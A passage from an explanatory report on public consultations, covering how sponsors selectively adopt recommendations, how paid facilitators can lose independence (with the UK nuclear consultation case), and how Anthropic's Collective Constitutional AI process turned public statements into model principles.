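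The members gave the government's response between 3.4 and 4.1 out of 10 on each of six themes. They had reason to be strict because they were judging what had become of their own work, and the scores measure satisfaction more than adoption. A source at the environment ministry told Natura Sciences that the result was no surprise and that the government had been open about disagreeing with the members on some measures, such as making serious environmental destruction a crime.

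Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government favoured recommendations based on incentives over those based on regulation, and responded more to detailed recommendations. The preference for incentives suggests selective uptake if regulations were politically harder to pass. The greater response to detailed recommendations may have a simpler explanation, since officials can more easily act on a proposal that specifies what to do.

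### Why selectivity is hard to measure

Someone has to decide which recommendations are costly, and the sponsor usually has the best information and the strongest interest in the answer. Suppose the airport persuades an evaluator that five of the cheap recommendations it adopted were costly. The airport would then be counted as adopting 15 of 20 cheap recommendations and 6 of 20 costly ones, and the gap would fall from 73 percentage points to 45 even though the airport had done nothing differently. Two people with no ties to the airport could prevent this by grading the costs separately before the airport announces its decisions. They would also need to agree on which kind of cost to grade. A subsidy can cost a government more money than a regulation and still be easier to adopt, because the regulation provokes opposition.

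Sponsors may also take credit for what they had already planned. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026) reports a comparison of 490 recommendations from six climate assemblies in western Europe, including the French one, with government policy. About 27% roughly matched it, and most of these repeated existing policy with minor differences. A government could therefore claim to have adopted many recommendations while changing little. In France, the convention's experts noted that the government's reply on agroecology (farming that works with natural processes) relied largely on earlier commitments and led to only two further actions.

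Partial adoption can turn a costly recommendation into one that costs the sponsor little. Members of the French convention wanted to ban advertising for the products that emit the most greenhouse gas. The bill restricted advertising for fossil fuels but not for the most polluting cars. The experts pointed out that energy companies hardly advertised fossil fuels anyway, preferring to promote their brand names or renewable energy. Giving this measure half a point would overstate how much the sponsor adopted. An evaluator could avoid the problem by estimating the cost of what the sponsor did as well as the cost of what participants asked for.

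An early count can exaggerate selectivity, because expensive changes usually take longer. In Missions Publiques' *Citizens' assemblies embody spaces of possibility and hope*, Graham Smith, who worked on both the Spanish study and the 2025 French tally, said that ambitious laws often take years and that this delay had added to the French members' sense of failure. But a sponsor can also use delay to refuse a proposal. The French bill postponed a charge on nitrogen fertiliser until after 2024 and made it conditional on emissions missing their targets and Europe having no similar measure. A single late count can mislead too. In Spain, councils had carried out 29 of the proposals for a time and then abandoned them.

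Sponsors are also right to refuse some costly recommendations. The French convention wanted shops to sell 35% of their goods without packaging by 2025 and 50% by 2030. Its own legal committee thought these dates were probably unrealistic, and the government chose 20% by 2030 for larger shops, about four times the existing level. Because the committee worked for the convention, its opinion makes the government's decision easier to defend. A sponsor's claim that a proposal is impractical needs more checking, especially if the sponsor accepts cheap proposals with similar practical problems.

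### Did the input cause the change?

A sponsor may do what the public asked without having been influenced by the request. If the airport stops landings at 2 a.m. after its neighbours ask it to, the cause may be their request or an airline's decision to move its freight elsewhere. Pfeffer examined the six climate assemblies using process tracing, in which a researcher works out what evidence each explanation would leave behind and then looks for it. The study, which used official documents, interviews and surveys of experts, found that assemblies had sometimes shifted the balance of power or sped up a decision, but that most recommendations had no such effect. The recommendations that did came mainly from assemblies to which political leaders had delegated authority and given active support.

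The most useful evidence of public influence is a dated record of the sponsor's plans from before the consultation. If an airport's earlier plans included 2 a.m. flights and its board minutes cite the neighbours' recommendation as a reason for cancelling them, the case for influence is strong. It is stronger if airports with similar traffic and no consultation kept their night flights.

The wording of a decision can also show where it came from. The convention's report contained a draft legal text requiring France's national farming plan to be compatible with its climate and biodiversity strategies. The government put this text directly into its bill, though it might have written something similar without the convention. Averchenkova and colleagues found that some of the convention's recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before it met, which makes it harder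 to argue that the government was already planning them.

### Requests that never reach the list

An adoption rate covers only recorded recommendations. Suppose the airport's facilitator leaves ten of the rejected costly recommendations out of the final report because they were "outside the scope". Of the 30 recommendations left in the report, the airport adopted 21 (70%), including one of the five costly ones. Selectivity falls from 73 points to 60, although the neighbours asked for the same things and got the same response.

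In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examine how US public agencies consult people about AI systems. They analysed 22 documents from three places and concluded that agencies record the input that fits their existing categories and filter out what would constrain them most, such as a demand not to use the system at all. They call this the "legibility trap".

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the child welfare agency uses a tool that scores families' risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. The county said it had prioritized community engagement and counted six meetings. It named staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge as participants, and the documents do not show any affected families taking part. Officials recorded discussion of whether the tool would collect new data, but not the objection researchers later heard from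 affected families, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger.

Detroit police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input. Opponents spoke at council hearings for years, including about the racial effects of using the technology in a mostly Black city. In 2020 the council heard them again and voted to extend the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that councillors treated the testimony as one preference to weigh against crime victims' wish for safety. But their evidence for the hearing is a public radio station's report, which shows more about how the councillors argued than about how the city kept its records.

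In Oakland, California, the council cannot approve new surveillance technology until it has considered the advice of a privacy commission and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute the public's stronger influence there to four conditions: the power to refuse was in law before any consultation began, the commission was independent of the police, the city had to justify each purchase, and it had to report on the technology's use every year. But the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commission had requested.

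The two researchers chose these cases to illustrate different forms of the problem, so the cases cannot show how common it is. The analysis also depends on their judgment of what is missing from a document, so they checked official documents against activists' statements or public testimony. Outsiders can repeat this check for a company's consultation if participants are free to publish what they asked for.

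### A promise to answer every recommendation

One possible remedy is for the sponsor to promise, before the consultation, to answer every recommendation with reasons. Sponsors often give none. Font and colleagues found that when Spanish councils dropped or significantly changed a proposal, they usually gave no public explanation. In France, the member of parliament Paula Forteza, in *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC* (2021), asked the environment minister on a citizen's behalf why the climate bill had only partly adopted the convention's proposals. Forteza renewed the question in January 2022, and it was still unanswered when the parliamentary term ended that June.

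The French government already has a duty to respond to a different body, the High Council on Climate, an official group of experts that evaluates the country's climate policy each year. The Haut Conseil pour le Climat's *Relancer l'action climatique face à l'aggravation des impacts* (2025) explains that the government has six months after each evaluation to set out what it has done and plans to do in response to the council's recommendations. This duty has not guaranteed good policy, since the council's seventh report still warned that the government's steering of climate action had weakened. Similarly, US agencies' duty to answer comments did not prevent their rules from tilting toward business.

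A promise to answer recommendations therefore works mainly by making it easier to see which ones the sponsor acts on. The sponsor has to acknowledge the recommendations it finds hard to accept and give a reason for each refusal, which outsiders can check. Because the French government replied to particular proposals, the convention's experts could notice when it was only citing existing policy. A useful answer would say whether the sponsor had already planned the change, what it altered and when it will finish. The promise should cover the recommendations as participants worded them, since a facilitator's summary could leave out the difficult ones.

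Promising to adopt everything is riskier. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) treats Macron's convention as a warning about promises that a state cannot keep. Delegating a limited decision may work better. In Spain, proposals from participatory budgets had a 51% chance of full adoption, compared with 30% for proposals from other consultations. Councils had already set the money aside, and residents often helped to oversee the spending. But councils willing to give up control of some money may also have been more willing to listen, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

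A company's promise to answer is also harder to enforce than an agency's legal duty, because participants usually cannot sue over a vague or missing reply. Participants can still judge the answers if the sponsor agrees in advance to reconvene them. The French convention met for an eighth session in February 2021, eight months after delivering its proposals, and 119 of the 150 members registered to vote on the government's response.

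## Can a paid facilitator stay independent?

In many consultations, the sponsor pays the facilitator, who writes the report that the sponsor then answers. Facilitator dependence exists when the facilitator relies on the sponsor for income, access or future work so much that displeasing the sponsor would harm the facilitator. A patient group that depends on company money at least has members who can complain to its board, whereas participants in a consultation usually go home after a day or two without seeing the facilitator's contract.

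### Who sells consultations, and to whom

A growing number of commercial organisations sell process design, facilitation and evaluation to governments and advocacy groups that want new ways to engage the public. Hendriks and Carson (2008), in *Can the market help the forum?*, called this a market in deliberation. Polling firms and consultancies compete in it with university departments and non-profit institutes. Cooper and Smith (2012), in *Organizing Deliberation*, interviewed 16 experienced practitioners from such organisations, eight in Britain and eight in Germany. Some sellers offer a branded method. For example, James Fishkin, a Stanford political scientist whose centre later worked with Meta, runs a kind of franchise for the deliberative poll. The poll surveys a representative sample before and after its members read briefing material, question experts and talk in small groups.

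Many American facilitation businesses are very small. *D&D Practitioners Survey* (Lee and Polletta, 2010) collected 434 responses from people who run public dialogues, most of them in the United States. The median respondent facilitated seven events a year, and the median budget was $6,000. Lee (2017) reports that half of the American professionals described themselves as independent consultants or sole practitioners, and lists businesses and industry trade groups among their clients, along with local governments and non-profits. The respondents chose to take part, so the survey may not represent the whole trade. But a facilitator who works alone on seven events a year would find it hard to lose a client who commissions three of them.

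Australian councils do much of their consultation work themselves and contract out the rest. For *Outsourcing local democracy?*, researchers invited 352 councils in four states to describe their practices in 2017, and 175 replied. These councils ran an average of 29 consultations a year, by their own account. In-house staff did all the planning and delivery at 23% of them and at least two thirds of it at another 62%. In a separate survey of 375 practitioners, about a quarter worked privately for fees. These private practitioners had worked on an average of 24 consultations in the past year, compared with 16 for all respondents.

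Consultants win repeat work partly through familiarity. *Public-private entanglements*, a study of planning consultants, found that trust and existing relationships mattered more than researchers had assumed. Hendriks and Carson's inventory lists 80 Australian deliberative processes from 1975 to 2006. Consultants organised 48 of them and, in an extreme case, a single consultant ran more than 36 for the government of Western Australia. The inventory probably over-represents that state, and a government that likes a method will naturally return to the person who knows it best. In Britain, one practitioner told Cooper and Smith that only three main companies competed for the large contracts. However, practitioners also said that clients usually hired them for a single project, and that the officials who had commissioned it soon moved on. A firm may therefore depend on its reputation across a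 department even when no single official can promise it more work.

Most of this research concerns public clients. A company that pays for a consultation usually has fewer duties to disclose its contracts and correspondence, so any pressure it puts on a facilitator is harder to see.

### How dependence works without instructions

Suppose an airport invites bids to run a consultation on night flights, and its brief offers three timetables. A bidder who expects residents to ask for a ban can say so and risk losing the job, or bid for the brief as written. Practitioners in Cooper and Smith's study often complained that clients limited the issues open to discussion in this way. One said that refusing a company's brief was "quite an expensive ethical stance to take", because another firm would certainly accept it.

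The winning bidder then drafts the briefing. The airport's engineers dislike a sentence about lost sleep and suggest "some residents report disturbance". The engineers know the subject better than the facilitator, and the new wording is defensible, so the facilitator accepts it. A dozen changes like this can tilt the briefing in the airport's favor, even if each one is reasonable.

At a consultation meeting, a resident asks why planes must land at night at all. The facilitator writes the question on a sheet headed "other issues" and returns to the timetables. Good moderators also set questions aside to keep a meeting from running on. But judging what is off-topic is harder when the client is watching. *Managing Divided Loyalties in the Emerging Profession of Community Engagement* draws on interviews with 20 senior Australian practitioners, some employed by public bodies and others working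 as consultants. One said it was difficult to answer a resident's straightforward question with a manager or an elected member in the room.

At the last stage, the report, "most residents opposed night flights" may become "residents expressed a range of views". Australian practitioners who had met interference said it usually came from senior officials and political advisers, and one described "a bit of push and shove" over the wording of reports. Another learned that an adviser planned to delete a recommendation that went against government policy, and replied that they would have to walk out if that happened. Facilitators who soften their own drafts in advance never receive a demand they could refuse, so both they and the sponsor can feel that nothing improper has happened.

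Throughout the consultation, the facilitator may be hoping for the next contract. An Australian consultant asked, "Are they going to pay me for coming up with the wrong answer?"

Suppose, as an invented example, that an airport supplies £80,000 of a facilitator's £200,000 yearly income, and that a blunt report would cut the chance of contract renewal from 80% to 50%. The expected loss is 0.3 × £80,000, or £24,000, which is 12% of the facilitator's income. For a firm earning £4 million, the same loss would be only 0.6% of income. This can matter even if the airport never threatens anyone, as long as the facilitator believes that clients prefer good news.

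### Reputation, conviction and codes

Facilitators reply that they have strong reasons to resist. Residents will not talk to a facilitator they regard as the sponsor's mouthpiece, which makes the service worthless to later clients as well. Suppose, in the same example, that a softened report has a 5% chance of being exposed and that exposure would cost the facilitator £150,000 of other work. The expected cost of softening is then £7,500, much less than the £24,000 at stake in a blunt report. If participants held the transcripts and the chance of exposure rose to 20%, the expected cost would be £30,000 and the blunt report would be the better business decision. Reputation can therefore restrain a facilitator, but only if outsiders can compare the report with what people said.

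Many facilitators also care about the work. *Participatory Enthusiasms* (Polletta, 2016) argues that organisers of public forums are often true believers, and Hendriks and Carson thought Australian consultants behaved more like a professional community than like market rivals. In Lee and Polletta's survey, respondents chose participants' satisfaction as a measure of success more often than sponsors' satisfaction. But participants can be satisfied with a consultation that avoided the important question. *The upsizing of public deliberation has downsized citizen expectations* (Lee, 2016) reports from fieldwork that participants tended to come away feeling better about civic life and content to leave larger political questions to the sponsors.

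Facilitators also disagree about whom they serve. Laurence Bherer, Mario Gauthier and Louis Simard sorted practitioners in Quebec into promoters, reformers, militants and facilitators, according to their commitment to impartiality and to commercial support for the project. Many of the senior Australians saw themselves as advocates for the community, although one warned that this could turn a practitioner into an opponent of the project. Several consultants said they avoided difficult clients, typically by claiming to be busy, or were willing to walk away. These are experienced people describing their own conduct, and beginners may be less able to turn work down. Turning down difficult clients also protects the facilitator more than the public, because those clients can hire someone less scrupulous.

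Cooper and Smith's interviewees from non-profit institutes felt less commercial pressure than those from private firms. One German practitioner said a non-profit did not have to accept everything that came in. But *Outsourcing local democracy?* calls it naive to assume universities care less about money. Practitioners' own views are not much help, since many of the Australians thought people in other kinds of organisation were more compromised than themselves.

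Professional codes have been weak. In Britain, a planned code of conduct became nine general principles in 2008. Some practitioners had feared that strict rules would prevent experiments, and others expected unprincipled rivals to undercut them whatever a voluntary code required. The International Association for Public Participation, the main professional body, has a code of ethics that members often cite. Its Australasian branch earned A$1.5 million of its A$1.9 million income in 2014–15 from training courses, so enforcing the code would mean disciplining its own customers.

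### The UK nuclear consultations

The market research profession had a code with a complaints procedure, and a dispute over nuclear power tested it. The sponsor was the British government, not a company, but it had a clear stake in the result.

In 2003 the government promised to hold the fullest public consultation before deciding to build new nuclear power stations. In 2006 it consulted on energy policy and concluded that nuclear power had a role in Britain's future supply. Greenpeace argued in court that the government had broken its promise (Landmark Chambers, *R(Greenpeace Limited) v Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*). In February 2007 Mr Justice Sullivan agreed and found the decision unlawful. The 2006 paper had set out no clear proposal and had given people too little information to respond to one. Powerbase's *Opinion Leader Research* quotes the judge calling the process "manifestly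 inadequate and unfair".

The government began consulting again in May 2007, stating its preliminary view that energy companies should have the option of building new nuclear stations. It hired the research firm Opinion Leader to run public meetings in nine places on 8 September, which more than 1,100 people attended. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, WWF and Green Alliance withdrew, saying that the presentations did not reflect the arguments fairly. Greenpeace complained to the Market Research Standards Board, the profession's disciplinary body, first briefly and then in Greenpeace (2007), a 33-page submission. In one example, reported by MrWeb, Greenpeace said organisers had buried the figure for how far nuclear power could cut British carbon emissions, 4%, at the back of a mass of information.

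The Market Research Standards Board judged Opinion Leader under a rule that required "reasonable steps" to avoid leading respondents towards a particular answer. According to the ruling, the firm had overall responsibility for the briefing material. Officials, a citizens' advisory board, 30 members of the public at a trial event and a group of outside interests, including environmentalists and the nuclear industry, reviewed drafts. The outside group had three days to read the early drafts before a workshop and five days to comment on a later version.

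Those last comments went to the government department, which decided how to respond and proposed the changes. Opinion Leader approved the changes without seeing all the comments. It did not check the material as a whole before the meetings, and it kept no record of who changed what, when or why. The Board accepted that the department was best placed to deal with technical points. But the firm had not seen every comment, so it could not know whether some raised matters that someone independent of the client should have decided. The Board also found several examples of inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced information that created "a material risk" of leading respondents.

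Greenpeace's own account, *Official ruling* (2008), said that the firm had "fixed" the consultation. The Board found, more narrowly, that the firm had failed to take reasonable steps, and did not say that anyone had set out to deceive. It dismissed four other grounds of complaint, according to Green in *Nuclear power consultation 'flawed'*. Opinion Leader rejected even the finding against it, and Daily Research News Online's *Nuclear Bust-Up for MRS and Opinion Leader* (2008) quoted the firm's claim that the Market Research Society was "not competent to assess" the new techniques.

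There were reasons to suspect that the firm depended on the government. An adviser to Gordon Brown, the prime minister, ran it, and Greenpeace said in *Brown's pollsters exposed for fixing public nuclear consultation* (2007) that the firm had earned millions of pounds from government contracts. However, the ruling does not examine the firm's income, and a rushed timetable and an unfamiliar method could have caused the same lapses. The best test would be whether the department's late changes mostly favoured nuclear power, but an investigator would need the missing record of changes to find out.

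The case also shows what an outside complaints body can and can't do. The Board established the drafting history in detail, which no participant could have done, and it upheld part of a campaigner's complaint without adopting the rest. But it took 13 months, and the government had already decided in January 2008, nine months before the ruling, to allow new nuclear stations. Research Live's *UK government stands by nuclear policy after MRS code breach* reported that the government saw no reason to reconsider. The Board said the breach was neither minor nor trivial, but it only notified the firm formally and required it to correct its process. It had no power over the client, and it could judge the firm only because the firm belonged to the society's partner scheme. A sole practitioner with no professional membership would not have faced such an inquiry. The court had more effect, since the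 government had to consult again, but it could act only because a public authority had broken a legally enforceable promise.

People can also request information from public sponsors. Someone later asked for the department's papers about Greenpeace's complaint and received only some of them. ICO's *Department of Energy and Climate Change* (2010), a decision by the UK's information regulator, found that all the requested papers counted as environmental information and upheld a complaint under the rules on public access to it. A private company would not normally have had to answer the request.

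### Measuring dependence

Observers can measure some of the conditions that encourage a facilitator to soften findings, though they cannot see the facilitator's motives. Most of the evidence is in contracts and accounts.

| Measure | What raises suspicion | Innocent explanation | Normally public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's share of the facilitator's income | A large share for several years | A new or specialised firm has few clients | No |
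| Repeat contracts | The sponsor keeps rehiring the facilitator without inviting other bids | The facilitator did good work and knows the subject | Often for governments, seldom for companies |
| Ownership of the data | Only the sponsor holds the votes and transcripts | Participants were promised privacy | Seldom, unless somebody publishes the data |
| Right to publish | The sponsor must approve the report | The sponsor wants to correct errors or protect trade secrets | No, unless the contract is public |
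| Publication of the contract | The sponsor refuses to release it | Companies keep most contracts confidential | Yes, since anyone can see whether it is available |
| Unwelcome results | The facilitator has a long record without one | Clients asked only about things people already supported | Partly, since a suppressed report leaves no trace |

The income share is the sponsor's payments, including those from its subsidiaries and from trade groups it funds, divided by the facilitator's total income. A single large project can distort one year's figure, so a three-year average is better. For a university centre, the relevant total is the centre's own budget, because a grant that is trivial to the university may pay most of the centre's staff.

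Repeat contracts are easier to count than to interpret. In the Western Australian case, one consultant worked very often for one government, but that doesn't show whether the reports presented the government too favourably. It would be a stronger sign if a facilitator won repeat work after favourable reports and lost it after critical ones, though one or two lost contracts could easily be chance.

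Rights over data and publication show more directly what a facilitator could do if a sponsor objected to the findings. A contract can reasonably give the sponsor two weeks to point out factual errors, but if the sponsor can withhold the report indefinitely, even a financially secure facilitator can't publish without its consent. A sponsor that expects an honest report has little reason to refuse these rights, so a refusal is a warning sign unless it protects participants' privacy or real trade secrets.

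A facilitator that has published few reports may never have had a result its sponsor disliked, even if it is independent. Suppose that three in ten honest consultations would displease their sponsors. A facilitator with three published reports would have a 34% chance (0.7³) of having no unwelcome results, so their absence is weak evidence of capture. With 20 reports, the chance would be below 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the results are statistically independent. Sponsors may avoid questions whose answers they expect to dislike, so a lack of unwelcome results is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. Judging whether a result was unwelcome also requires knowing what the sponsor wanted beforehand. The British government had published its preference for nuclear power, but companies often keep their preferences private.

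### Paying through someone else

Pooled funding is meant to remove the link between one sponsor's approval and the facilitator's next job. Several sponsors pay into a fund, and a board that none of them controls chooses the facilitator, receives the report and pays the bill. In the airport example, the £24,000 penalty for a blunt report would largely disappear, because the airport would no longer decide on renewal.

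Some of the facilitator's dependence may move to the fund. If five airports contribute equally, any one can threaten a fifth of the fund's budget by leaving, and all five dislike a ban on night flights. The fund protects independence better when its contributors have opposing interests, or when they commit money for several years and cannot withdraw it after an unfavourable report. Charitable funding avoids the company's commercial interest, but it adds a donor with its own preferences and does not control how the sponsor uses the result. Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, an ethnographic critique of the field, argues that citizens' panels now help to produce agreed recommendations that institutions can present as the people's voice.

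Paying a facilitator through an intermediary does little good if the sponsor can still rewrite the briefing. In the nuclear consultation, the Central Office of Information, the government's communications agency, managed Opinion Leader's contract for the department. But the agency was part of the same government, and the department still controlled the last round of edits.

A permanent public body would be more independent of any one client. One of Cooper and Smith's interviewees said that Peter Dienel, who devised a German form of citizens' jury, called in the 1970s for an "accounts court for citizen participation". *Developing the Public Participation Field* (Bherer, Gauthier and Simard, 2021) examined how independent public bodies for participation can bring sponsors' practices closer together. Such bodies need steady public money, and companies would have to agree to use them. Legal backing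 is not enough by itself. *Can Deliberative Engagement Practices 'revitalise Democracy'?*, a case study of an Australian state's 2020 law on local consultation, found that organisational pressures left the new practices open to co-option.

Contract terms are cheaper and can take effect with the next consultation. The sponsor could publish the contract, pay the full fee whatever the result, and let the facilitator release the report after a short period for corrections. An independent archive could hold the anonymised data. The facilitator could log every change to the briefing, with who asked for it and why. The Standards Board thought such a log necessary in the nuclear case. A ban on working for the same sponsor again for a year or two would be a stronger safeguard, but it would deprive sponsors of their most experienced facilitators and could ruin a sole practitioner.

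A facilitator who demands these terms may lose the job to one who does not. Some Australian practitioners try to get their association's code of ethics into tender documents, so that the same conditions apply to every bidder. But sponsors write the tenders, so a sponsor that wants a compliant facilitator can leave the code out.

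## How did Anthropic and OpenAI gather public input, and what did they adopt?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic did so in 2023 with an outside facilitator, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), whose staff also helped lead the research. OpenAI used its own researchers in 2025 and used an AI model for part of the analysis. An AI company has to make many small decisions to turn people's remarks into rules that a model can follow, whereas an airport can act on "no flights after 11 p.m." as it stands. Both companies released data, so outsiders can check some of those decisions.

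### What Anthropic asked, and whom

Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude partly by a method called Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles, the constitution, guides the training. In 2023 the constitution had 58 principles, which employees had compiled from sources such as the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and from their own experience with language models. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic acknowledged that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing a model's values, and described an attempt to draw up a constitution with the public.

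The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. According to the instructions, the results would become rules for training a chatbot. Participants could not reply to one another, so the process, which Anthropic calls deliberation, was closer to an opinion poll in which the respondents write most of the questions.

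The organisers started the voting with 21 statements of their own, to show people what a usable statement looked like. In pilots without examples, people had been confused and had proposed things outside the scope. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by CIP and Anthropic, reports that seven of the 21 came directly from Anthropic's constitution. The others covered a range of opinions, including a duty to put marginalised communities first and a duty to protect free speech even when the content might be harmful. The organisers doubted that the 21 statements affected the outcome, because only the first few voters would have seen mostly these. That is reasonable for the votes, but people also learn from examples what sort of thing to ask for, and the ones the paper quotes all concern the chatbot's behaviour, not the company's.

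The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but limits in its data ruled out matching by race. Candidates qualified only if they picked generative AI in two screening questions, as a topic they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and as one they had read news about in the past four months. In pilots without this screening, participants submitted off-topic statements, including one about a vacation.

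Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But someone can easily have heard of ChatGPT without having both talked and read about it recently. The sample therefore represents adults who were already following AI. People who had paid it no attention may want something different from a chatbot they encounter without choosing to, for example at a bank or benefits office.

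### From public statements to 75 principles

CIP moderated the statements without Anthropic, using criteria the two had chosen beforehand. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly worded or technically infeasible, and those about the product's capabilities. Where possible it reworded a statement instead of deleting it, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

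Some of the deleted statements were requests that a constitution cannot carry out. One participant wanted the AI to report illegal activity, and another wanted to keep people with a criminal record from using it. A list of principles for choosing between two answers can do neither, so the decision was technically sound. But Anthropic could have considered changing its monitoring or its terms of use in response, and a separate list of requests to the company would have preserved these statements. Pandey and Saxena found US agencies filtering input in a similar way.

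According to Anthropic, participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 passed moderation, and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each. These figures are not quite consistent, because 38,252 votes from 1,002 people would average 38 each. An average of 34 would require roughly 1,110 to 1,140 voters, which is possible because the organisers later removed some participants as invalid. Since 1,127 falls within that range, it may be the number of voters before that removal. If so, the number of submitted statements is unknown, and moderators may have removed far fewer than the three quarters that the published figures imply. Anthropic released the data from before and after processing, so somebody could check this.

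The organisers next had to choose which of the 275 statements had enough support. Polis had sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, one of them nearly twice the size of the other. The organisers scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus", which with two groups is

consensus = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, its score is 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with another statement, its score is only 0.67, although about 86% of all voters support it. The measure protects the smaller group from being outvoted, and it also favours statements that hardly anyone would object to.

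The cut-off was 0.723, so the first of these statements would have entered the public constitution and the second would not. The organisers reached that figure by counting 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's 58 principles, then taking public statements from the top of the ranking until they also had 95. Huang and colleagues explained that a constitution of about the same length and density was more likely to work with the existing training method, and that no cut-off was the "true" one. Although the public's votes determined the ranking, the number of statements adopted depended on the length of Anthropic's own document. Since the median score was 0.70, fewer than half of the surviving statements were adopted.

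The statements that failed included "AI should not give advice" and a proposal not to train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, both of which had little support overall. Two opposing statements, one placing the common good above individual rights and the other placing individual liberty above collective welfare, divided the groups and also failed. A model still has to respond when such values conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledged leaving those trade-offs to the model.

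Researchers then merged statements that expressed the same idea, for example combining three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination into one principle. They did this because participants had not seen every statement, so some had probably repeated an idea without knowing that it was already there. Merging affects training because repeated ideas have more weight. Anthropic's own constitution, by contrast, kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless". Anthropic conceded that keeping the public's duplicates would in some ways have preserved majority opinion better, and was not sure that it had made the right choice.

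Finally, the researchers rewrote each statement in the form the training method uses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They seem to have changed little else. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* includes spelling mistakes and some odd requests, such as choosing the response that is "least scary" or has "the least jealousy towards humans". A company polishing the list for its own benefit would probably have removed these.

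| Stage | Number left | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Statements submitted | 1,127, as published | Participants |
| Statements after moderation | 275 | CIP, under criteria chosen with Anthropic |
| Ideas with enough consensus | 95 | Participants' votes, with a cut-off taken from Anthropic's constitution |
| Principles in the public constitution | 75 | Researchers, by merging and rewording |

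The researchers compared the two constitutions by hand and found that about half of the concepts overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the chatbot should do than what it should avoid. It had no principles on medical, legal or financial advice, which three of Anthropic's covered, or on offending non-Western audiences, which four covered. The second omission is unsurprising because the sample was entirely American.

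### Testing the public constitution

Anthropic trained two small models, one on each constitution, and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps. Any consistent difference between the models should therefore come from the constitutions. During training, a grader model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Many such choices train a preference model to score answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score highly.

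The public model and the model trained on Anthropic's constitution did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it. One of the largest improvements was on disability. The public model was also more likely to answer controversial questions that have a factual answer. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

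Anthropic reported that people found the two models equally helpful and harmless. Huang and colleagues described one difference, a 22-point gap in the harmlessness ratings, as "only just statistically significant". The ratings work like those in chess, and a gap this small means that raters would prefer one model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues write that the model trained on Anthropic's constitution came out ahead, but their table labels the same row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.

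These tests show that a constitution written largely by the public can produce a usable model, but not that the model followed the public's principles, which neither Anthropic nor Huang and colleagues measured directly. The results may also understate what the public constitution could do, because both models were trained on the same prompts, some of which were irrelevant to the public's principles. Anthropic called this "likely a mistake".

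### What reached Claude

The public model was a research model, and Claude kept using the constitution that employees had written. In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic reported adding one principle from Collective Constitutional AI, to encourage respect for disability rights.

There is good evidence that the public caused this change. None of Anthropic's 58 principles mentioned disability, the fourteenth of the public's 75 did, and Anthropic named the consultation as the source of the change. But the change is small. If half of the public's principles already had a counterpart in Anthropic's constitution, about 37 did not, and Anthropic credited the consultation with only one addition. Staff may have drawn on other public principles without recording it, and some of the 37, such as "most convenient" or "most worthwhile", would give a model very little guidance. The selectivity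 formula is not very informative for a single adoption, and nobody has graded the costs of the principles Anthropic left out.

Anthropic had not promised to adopt the results, and it called the work an experiment in its policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (December 2023). But participants had read an invitation to pick rules for "our AI Chatbot". Some could easily have believed they were deciding how Claude would behave, when they were deciding how a test model would.

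In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff. The company said it had sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. Experts can catch mistakes in an argument that a thousand voters would miss, but they don't represent the public. Anthropic announced no public vote alongside the document.

### The Collective Intelligence Project

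Two CIP staff members, Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth, led the project jointly with two people from Anthropic. CIP alone decided which statements to remove, so the sponsor did not control individual deletions. But because CIP had helped lead the project, it was judging its own work when it wrote in its announcement, "We'd call this a success!" CIP also wrote that it hoped companies would build similar processes into their main models.

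It is hard to say how much CIP depended on Anthropic, because neither organisation stated in its announcement whether Anthropic paid CIP. At about that time, CIP was advertising for its first hire, an operations lead. Access to AI companies would have been valuable to such a small organisation, because it wanted to show that public input could change how real models behave.

CIP was also working with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, in the same year. In *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, an article for OpenAI's forum, Andresen (2023) described a partnership in which OpenAI and CIP would test "alignment assemblies", CIP's name for processes that bring public views into AI development. A second partner makes a facilitator less dependent on the first, but CIP's work on models still needed the cooperation of a few companies, none of which was obliged to cooperate.

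### OpenAI's grants and early pilots

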